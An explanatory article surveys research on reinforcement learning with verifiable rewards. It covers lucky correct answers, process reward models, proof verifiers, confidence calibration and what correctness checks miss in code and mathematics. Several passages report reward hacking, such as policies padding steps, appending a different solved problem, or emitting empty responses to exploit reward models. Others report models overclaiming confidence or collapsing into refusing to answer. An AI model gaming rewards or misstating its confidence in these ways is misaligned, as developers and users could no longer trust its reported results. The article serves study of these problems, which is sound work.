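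In the other two solutions, the reasoning itself was wrong. One question was which property of a violin changes, and in which direction, when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of a resonance falls, but the question was about its frequency. The answer was still right, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too.

The two studies used different standards, so the difference between their figures (50% and 16% of right answers with some flaw) doesn't measure how much models have improved. Guo and colleagues counted unjustified conclusions as errors, while Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because the solution left out its proof. Yeadon's labellers also had access to the right answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

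Lucky answers matter more in training than one would expect from these overall rates, because they make up a larger share of the right answers on hard problems. Suppose faulty reasoning leads to the right answer in 2% of attempts at any problem. If the model also solves a problem properly in 80% of attempts, about one right answer in 41 is lucky, but if it does so in only 2% of attempts, half are lucky. GRPO also gives right answers their largest advantage when they are rare, so it most strongly reinforces the right answers that are most likely to be lucky.

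*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind correct answers. The scores were lower on problems that the model being trained had rarely solved beforehand. On some of these problems, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training.

The written reasoning may have little to do with the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a solution that sets up a wrong equation, gets x = −827 from it, and on the next line states the correct answer, x = 73.

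*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models need written reasoning by training some to answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence on the answer and gave little support for it, models trained with and without reasoning ended within about 5 percentage points of each other on average. On tasks where the reasoning strongly influenced or supported the answer, models trained with reasoning did 18 points better.

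### Rewarding individual steps

Researchers were comparing rewards for answers with rewards for steps before the term RLVR existed. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that the two produced similarly accurate answers to grade-school problems, but that correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected human labels for individual steps of solutions to competition problems. A reward model trained on these labels was better at identifying correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

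A reward model of this kind, called a process reward model, estimates the probability q that the latest step is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses log q as the reward for each step. This gives more detailed feedback than judging only the final answer, but labels for steps are expensive, and the textbook warns that a policy may learn to write steps that only sound correct.

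The way the step scores are combined can also create loopholes. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so if the rewards are added up, an extra step can never raise the total. Ten steps with a q of 0.95 add up to −0.51, which is worse than the −0.36 for a single step with a q of 0.70. Averaging can instead reward padding. If good steps score 1 and bad ones 0, a four-step solution with one bad step averages 0.75, but adding 16 trivial good steps raises this to 0.95.

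*ScalePRM* (2025) describes experiments in which policies learned to exploit process reward models. Some policies wrote more and more steps as their reward rose, while others reduced their solutions to a single step. Another policy attempted the given problem, then added a different problem and its solution. The reward model gave the whole response full marks even though the original attempt had failed. With two of the reward models, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps.

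In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some policies ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses that scored highly. Changing the base model used for the reward model stopped this, but the policy then put its entire solution into one long step.

Rewarding both the reasoning steps and the final answer may help. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models and examined their reasoning on 45 questions. Rewarding only the steps raised accuracy from 33% to 64%, the highest in the comparison. Giving the final answer a weight of 10% produced valid reasoning most often, though in only 60% of solutions.

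Some methods get more information about the reasoning without scoring any steps. In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) gave a model its own written reasoning on multiple-choice questions and asked it separately whether each option was correct. Reasoning that led to more correct verdicts became the preferred response in a preference pair. On a test of logical reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 69.5% with this method and 67.8% with an earlier method that built its pairs only from final answers. The gains on two other tests were between one and two points.

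### Training models to check whole proofs

A language model can also judge a complete argument, but giving it the right answer may not help it find mistakes in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in their physics solutions, with and without the reference answer. Knowing the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

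The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. They apparently relied heavily on whether the solution's final answer matched the one they were given.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to judge proofs without a reference solution. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list any problems it found and give its own score. Its reward was lower the further its score was from the experts' score.

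This reward had the same weakness as a reward for final answers, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. On held-out proofs, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

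The verifier then served as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess each of its own proofs, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

If a proof scores 0, describing it as perfect earns nothing, while correctly identifying its flaws earns 0.24. Fixing the flaws before submitting the proof can earn the full 1. Before this training, the policy tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors in them.

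As the proofs improved, the team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and kept only the criticisms that the second model confirmed. In the last two training rounds, labels produced this way replaced human ones entirely. The final system solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grading. However, for each of the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

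### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

A final answer also doesn't show how likely the model was to get it right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for a researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to argue that training and testing methods reward guessing.

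If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday gets 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

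GRPO discourages abstaining when only correct answers earn a reward. Suppose eight attempts at a question produce two right answers, three wrong ones and three responses of "I don't know". The last six all get the same negative advantage, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then

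p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so answering is better than abstaining. At 70%, the average is −0.2, and "I don't know" is the better response.

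### Training with penalties for wrong answers

GRPO discards the scale of rewards, so it can remove the effect of a penalty for wrong answers that rises with the confidence threshold t. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0 when t = 0.5, and −9 and 0 when t = 0.9, but the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that most groups contain only one or two different rewards. They think this explains why an earlier attempt to train one model to follow many thresholds failed.

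They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the size of the penalty but lets questions with high thresholds dominate training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down the rewards for those questions. By the end of training, the reward on a question with threshold t was 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The scaling doesn't change when a question is worth answering, because it multiplies all the rewards for that question by the same positive number.

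When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the threshold, but at 0.9 at least 90% of its answers should have been correct.

Training with penalties can also make a model abstain from nearly everything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that answers with probability a and abstains otherwise. If answering every question would lose points on average, training lowers a. Because the model uses shared parameters to decide when to answer, it also becomes less likely to answer questions that it could answer well.

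The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent the model from learning to stop answering, because the penalty's effect on the decision to answer, like the reward's, is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model answers less often, the average reward rises from a negative number towards 0, so the training curve seems to show improvement. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering some questions within ten training steps, even though it could still solve them.

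GRPO makes this worse when answers are rare. If only one of eight responses gives an answer, its advantage is +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. This moves the threshold for answering to 50%, even if the developer intended 90%. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Learning stops once every response in a group is an abstention. He and colleagues may have avoided this partly because they mixed low and high thresholds, so answering was often worthwhile.

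### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question and state its confidence, then leaving out low-confidence answers when the model is in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already designed a suitable reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

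If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is 0 when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

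The formula needs both parts. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one causes a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then score at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate error with zero stated confidence.

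Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
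| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibrated reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%).

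The model trained only on correctness has the scores we would expect if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. It was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and 46% of the time on the other datasets, and its calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.46. The model never had to state its confidence during training. But prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.34, so the reward made much more difference than the prompt.

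A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have no calibration error. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the calibrated reward gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its calibration error was still high on unfamiliar datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

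The calibrated reward does not depend on the reasoning either. The solution that reaches 400 through two cancelling mistakes would receive a reward of 0.9975 if the model stated 95% confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning.

Other researchers have had trouble getting the calibrated reward to work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The team did little tuning, so better settings might have worked.

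One possible cause, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. If a model almost always states a confidence above 90%, it rarely gets the chance to earn a higher reward for stating 60%. In the Qwen3 experiments, imitation training from the same starting point did better, reducing the calibration error to 0.03.

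## How much of what people want from mathematics and code does correctness cover?

A solution can have the right answer, sound reasoning and an accurate statement of confidence, and people may still prefer a different one. On the counting problem, one correct solution lists all 999 numbers and crosses out the multiples of 2 and 5. Another uses the fact that a number is divisible by neither 2 nor 5 exactly when it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Four in every ten numbers do, so there are 400 below 1,000. A verifier gives both solutions a reward of 1, but most readers would probably choose the second.

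Correctness is easier to check in mathematics and programming than in almost any other field. If correctness leaves out much of what people want even in these two fields, it will leave out more in others.

### Predicting which answer people choose

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied choices that people had already made for their own reasons, instead of asking annotators to compare texts. Their dataset covers 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from mathematics and software to news and jokes. Only about 16 million of its 317 million judgements are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest come from totals such as likes. The 42 prediction tasks include predicting which answers askers accepted on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and which pull requests (proposed changes to a software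 project) maintainers merged.

The team compared three kinds of predictor:

| Predictor | What it uses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | Results of automatic checks | Whether a code change breaks a test |
| Programs and written criteria | These results, plus a language model's scores on criteria stated in words | Whether every inference in a proof is justified |
| Full text | The text itself, with or without these scores | Any pattern in the writing, including qualities that nobody has named |

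The checks and criteria came from several automatic methods that identified differences between the texts people chose and the ones they didn't. The full-text predictor is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and their outcomes.

The study measures accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". For accepted answers, this is the chance that a predictor gives a random accepted answer a higher score than a random unaccepted one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Spangher and colleagues treat whatever the full-text predictor achieves above 0.5 as shared preference, and calculate how much of it the written criteria capture:

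(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with full text − 0.5)

If the criteria reach 0.66 and the full text reaches 0.70, where chance is 0.50, the criteria capture 80% of the shared preference (0.16/0.20).

Depending on the task, programs and written criteria together missed 8–26% of shared preference in mathematics and 8–28% in software. Programs that check correctness missed at least 20% in mathematics when used alone. They were especially poor at predicting which answers were accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55, compared with 0.65–0.66 for the written criteria. The full text added a little more information. When the full-text predictor and the criteria favored different answers to the same question, the predictor's choice was the accepted one 1.4 times as often as the criteria's.

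### What a low score for correctness can mean

A correctness checker could have an AUC of only 0.55 at predicting which answers people accept, even if people insisted on correct answers. Suppose askers never accept a wrong answer, 10% of the unaccepted answers are wrong, and the checker is perfect. In comparisons between accepted and unaccepted answers, it scores the accepted answer higher 10% of the time and ties the other 90%. Its AUC is 0.10 + 0.90/2, or 0.55. Correctness predicts little here because nearly all the answers are correct, so a low AUC doesn't show that people hardly care about it.

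Something similar happened in another of the study's tasks. The team collected 25,454 solutions from the forum of Art of Problem Solving, a site about competition mathematics, and predicted which ones took the same approach as the site's reference solutions. Automatic checks reached an AUC of 0.71, and a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.73. Among the 6,140 solutions with a confirmed right answer, these scores fell to 0.56 and 0.59. Much of the earlier success had come from separating full solutions from fragments, side comments and wrong answers. (Taking the same approach as a reference solution is only a rough sign of quality, so this task says more about correctness than about taste.)

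The correctness checks for Mathematics Stack Exchange were probably also weak, because answers there are often explanations or proofs in ordinary prose, which a program can't easily check. The written criteria that worked best were whether every inference is justified, whether the argument has hidden assumptions, and whether it is brief and clear. The first two are about correctness, as judged by a language model. The gap between 0.55 and 0.65 therefore comes partly from errors and omissions that the programs couldn't detect, and partly from qualities other than correctness.

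Recorded choices also depend on circumstances, such as when an answer was posted. In 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question on the site, the earlier answer did better 67.3% of the time, while the longer one did better only 52.9% of the time. Posting early predicted success about as well as the written criteria predicted acceptance. The team balanced the data and adjusted the predictors' scores to remove such influences, but some traces remained. The vote data, for example, still contained notes such as "edit" and "added", which writers tend to insert after an answer has attracted attention, so the full-text predictor could have used them to recognise popular answers.

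Some of the 8–26% that the written criteria missed may therefore have nothing to do with mathematical taste. But the gap did not close when the team searched for more criteria, improved the prompts, tried stronger judges or combined the scores differently. No experts in the field wrote criteria for the study, so better ones may exist.

### Tests passed and instructions followed

Programmers often want more than working code, and a program can check some of these other requirements too. If someone asks for a Fibonacci function that uses a loop, a function that calls itself instead could pass every test without meeting the request. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checks for 30 instructions of this kind, such as keeping lines short, limiting the number of branches in a function or documenting the code in a certain format. They added five instructions to each of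 about 2,200 programming problems and tested 31 language models.

They then compared the results with the models' coding ratings on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, which draw on more than 800,000 votes. For each model, they calculated

α × (instructions followed) + (1 − α) × (problems solved)

and looked for the value of α that best predicted the ratings. On everyday programming tasks, it was 0.4 for a correlation based on the ratings themselves and 0.7 for one based only on the models' ranks. The best mixture was clearly better than either measure alone, both on these tasks and on contest problems. When the researchers used only one measure, following instructions predicted the models' ranks better on everyday tasks, by more than 0.1, while solving problems was the better predictor on contest problems.

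The best mixture was bound to do at least as well as either measure alone, because α could be 0 or 1 and the researchers chose it using the same ratings they were predicting. The voters also hadn't necessarily asked for any of the 30 things. A model that follows instructions about line length probably follows other instructions too, so the measure may reflect how well a model follows instructions in general. But the result suggests that developers could check more of what programmers want than tests alone cover.

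Rewarding both correctness and instruction-following would involve some trade-off. The models solved about 6–7% fewer problems when five instructions were added. When given all five at once, the best model followed every one on only 47% of everyday tasks.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers decided whether they would use individual patches, which ratings from a public website don't show. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

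The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

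Some rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or failure to follow the project's conventions. In other cases, the patch didn't fix the bug or broke something else, errors that the tests had missed but better tests could catch. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality.

The study probably understates what AI models can contribute. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

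Passing the tests still mattered a great deal, even though maintainers may reject working code for its style. For 27 of the bugs, the maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found an acceptable patch for only one bug.

Broken tests explain much less about maintainers' everyday decisions. Among roughly 50,000 GitHub pull requests, Spangher and colleagues found that only 1.8% broke a test that had passed before, presumably because contributors usually run the tests first. Maintainers rejected 19.4% of the requests that broke tests, compared with 15.4% overall. A change can also break an outdated test on purpose. Even if maintainers had rejected all the requests that broke tests, using broken tests to predict their decisions would have given an AUC of only 0.56. Predicting from the project alone gave 0.71, compared with 0.63 for all the programs and written criteria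 combined.

Maintainers' trust in the contributor may account for part of this. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of those they decided on, and gave no reason for 61% of their rejections. The acceptance rate rose with the agent's record in the same project, from about a third to 70%. Merged changes deleted more old code relative to what they added than rejected ones did, but were no more likely to include tests or measurements.

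The researchers ran some of the changes to see whether they worked as claimed. Of 30 merged changes, 18 met the study's standard, 3 gave a smaller improvement than promised, and 9 gave no significant improvement or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected changes, only 6 worked as claimed. Maintainers may therefore have been fairly good at choosing the better changes, but the comparison is rough because the team selected and tested the two groups differently. Still, a model trained to get its changes merged would learn from many cases where a maintainer accepted a change that didn't work as claimed.

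### Code that is hard to build on

A program that works may still be hard to change later. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, tested for this with 21 small C++ projects. In one project, AI systems had to extend an addition function to several types of number, one step at a time. Of the 23 systems, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. All the copies returned the right sums, but every new type would need another copy, whereas a single general definition would have covered all the types.

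Each project had ordinary tests and a hidden check on how the code was organised. Across all systems and projects, 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed the tests but failed the hidden check. That is more than a quarter of the results that passed the tests. Zhu and colleagues based the hidden checks on their own view of good design and didn't ask other developers whether they would object to the code that failed.

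In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how code written by an AI agent affects later work on it. They removed the contents of some functions from real software projects and had an agent write them again, keeping only versions that passed the original tests. The agent then had to fix a bug or add a feature, starting from either its own version or the original human one. The table shows the change in its success rate, in percentage points, when it started from its own code rather than the human code.

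| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The agent did worse with its own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of these differences are tiny. The last row compares only 16 tasks, so 6.2 points is one task, and every figure in the second row also represents a single task. The overall pattern is more convincing, because in the 454 cases where an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, it was the human version 64% of the time.

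Standard measures of complexity and length mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked inputs and handled errors were better predictors. This suggests that the two versions behaved differently in situations that the first set of tests didn't cover, so part of what looks like poor maintainability may be incorrect behavior that those tests missed. The human code also had an advantage because developers wrote the later task and its tests with that code in mind.

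Some differences between working programs are matters of taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solved the same problem but differed in comments, division into functions, computational complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale. For one Fibonacci function, one expert strongly preferred the version with a comment at nearly every step, while the other two preferred the one with few. A reward for comments would improve the code for the first expert and make it worse for the others.

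Language models may also be poor judges of these preferences. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two styles described in words, and then between two snippets written in those styles. The models often contradicted themselves. Some that seemed consistent were choosing by position, and switched to the other snippet when the researchers reversed the order.

### Proofs that are hard to follow

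Early reasoning models had problems with readability. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, mixed languages. By 2026, AI systems could write proofs of open problems in fluent mathematical prose, but the proofs could still be very hard to understand.

The blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes a problem in theoretical computer science that the post's author had worked on and shared with other researchers for years, but that nobody had solved. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that the model first try to prove it NP-hard, which would mean that probably no efficient general method for solving it exists. The model produced a proof on its first attempt, after nearly an hour.

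The proof was more than seven pages long and introduced so much notation that the author, who works in this area, couldn't keep it all in mind or see the intuition behind it. Both researchers used AI to search for mistakes and found none. The author believed the proof was correct but decided that finding another would be easier than understanding it. The new proof was two pages long and established a slightly stronger result.

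The post distinguishes two purposes of a proof, making sure that a statement is true and explaining why. These used to go together, because the best way for mathematicians to be sure of a result was to understand it. Computer-aided proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, separated them. The author now expects many more proofs that people trust because AI has checked them, but that nobody has time to understand. A reward for correctness serves only the first purpose, so it would give the seven-page proof and the two-page proof the same score.

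This is one researcher's experience with one proof, and people generally find their own arguments easier to follow. AI proofs can also be short and clear. Physics World describes an AI solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. The proof was less than a page long and took a new approach. The mathematician Jared Lichtman compared it to the proofs in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs.

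Even the hard-to-read proof was useful because it was probably correct. The author learned from it which way the problem would turn out, and so what to try to prove. A clear but mistaken argument for the opposite conclusion could have led the author to look for an efficient method that probably doesn't exist.

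## Does training on one kind of signal improve the other kind of task?

Even in mathematics and code, people want more than correct answers, so developers who want a good general-purpose model also train on preferences. How much they need of each signal depends on how much training on it also improves the other kind of task. For example, training on problems like the counting one might improve a model's advice about the missed birthday dinner, and the reverse might also happen.

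A model trained on mathematics with a verifier and one trained on conversation with a reward model differ in both their prompts and their reward, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied prompts and reward separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). Each of their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times, which took about three hours on eight GPUs. All the runs used PPO, an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, compares each reward with a second model's prediction of it.

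The mathematics prompts were competition problems from MATH. The chat prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and included a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. On mathematics, the reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that had no access to the reference answers. On chat prompts, it always came from the reward model.

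The AIME scores in the table are averages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compares the tested model's responses to everyday requests with responses from an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for response length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
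| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training raised MATH-500 scores by 93% as much as training with the verifier did, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics. On the harder AIME problems, its gain was 61% as large. Training with the verifier raised AlpacaEval scores by 45% as much as chat training did. Using more checkable prompts doesn't seem to close that gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

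The choice of reward mattered more when the prompts allowed different kinds of answers. With 5,000 multi-subject questions as prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1% to 47.8%. With competition problems, the same change added only 4.4 points.

### Why did mathematics improve without a verifier?

One possible reason is that the reward model already recognises correct answers fairly well, so on mathematics prompts it works like a verifier that makes mistakes. That could explain the third row of the table but hardly the fourth, where the policy saw only about 220 mathematics prompts. (The chat prompts were less open-ended than their name suggests, though. About a third came from FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks, many of which have right answers.)

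A better explanation is that the starting model could already do much of the mathematics, and almost any sensible training makes it do so more reliably. Given 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the starting model solved 33.3% of them at least once. That share rose to only 38.9% after training with the verifier and 36.7% after chat training. A run with just 1,000 chat prompts reached 76.4% on MATH-500.

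*When Domains Interact* (2026) found something similar in the same base model. The model's MATH-500 score rose by about 20 points after training on any of four subjects, including puzzles, but its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on those subjects. MATH-500 is therefore one of the easiest benchmarks on which to find transfer. Some of its problems may also have been in the Qwen models' pretraining data, and Yin and colleagues had no run with random rewards for comparison. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the verifier and chat training again had similar effects, but the gains were only 16 and 18 problems out of 500.

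The verifier's 2.6-point lead on AIME is also uncertain. When Yin and colleagues trained one of their other configurations twice, the two runs differed by 1.5 points on AIME. With an 8-billion-parameter model, chat training scored higher, 15.7% to 13.5%.

The verifier's effect on conversation probably has a simple cause too, which is that the model learned to finish its answers. The starting model hit the length limit on 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses, but on only 3.2% after training on mathematics with the verifier. Most of the AlpacaEval gain came in the first five passes through the prompts, which took the score to 27.2%. The next ten passes added less than three points, while chat training raised its score from 42.4% to 61.2% over the same ten. On the Llama model, which could already answer requests, the verifier added 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and chat training added 14.3.

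### The same comparison with a different model

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. They mainly tested whether a model answers everyday requests better if it writes out its reasoning first, with a reward model scoring only the answer. They trained one version of the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning and answers, and another to imitate only its answers, then trained both with GRPO.

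| Training after imitation | MATH-500, no reasoning | MATH-500, reasoning | AlpacaEval, no reasoning | AlpacaEval, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.0% | 18.8% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 18.8% | 19.4% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 21.4% | 24.0% | 36.6% | 39.0% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 21.5% | 24.7% | 25.3% | 28.5% |

Training on mathematics with a verifier did not improve AlpacaEval scores here, which fits the Llama results of Yin and colleagues. The effect of chat training on mathematics was less consistent. In the version without reasoning, it raised mathematics scores by 5.8 points, compared with 8.5 for training with the verifier. In the reasoning version, it raised them by only 0.6 points, compared with 5.9. Perhaps chat training mainly taught the model to work through a problem before answering, which the reasoning version had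 already learned by imitation. If so, the near tie in the Yin study depends on starting with a model that hadn't yet learned to reason at length. Yin and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens in training and did not test long reasoning.

Some gains of this kind only make up for losses earlier in training. In another of Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, imitation without reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 54.0%. Chat training then raised it to 65.8%, still well below the original model's score.

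*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) seems to point the other way. It reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning carry their gains over to other tasks, including some that need little reasoning. But it compares them with models that learned mathematics by imitation, which transferred much worse. Yin and colleagues saw the same contrast, since imitating solutions to mathematics problems raised the AlpacaEval score only from 4.3% to 5.2%. Training with a verifier can therefore transfer better than imitation and still improve conversation far less than training with a reward model.

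### Would people agree with the judges?

Language models produced all the conversation scores above, and the judge and the reward model may both favor responses that people would not. Yin and colleagues rescored some of their models with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chat training still beat training on mathematics with a verifier on AlpacaEval, but the scores fell from 61.2% and 29.9% to 21.9% and 8.9%. Correcting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting also left chat training ahead, by 77.0% to 62.8%. Chat training therefore seems to improve conversation more, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge.

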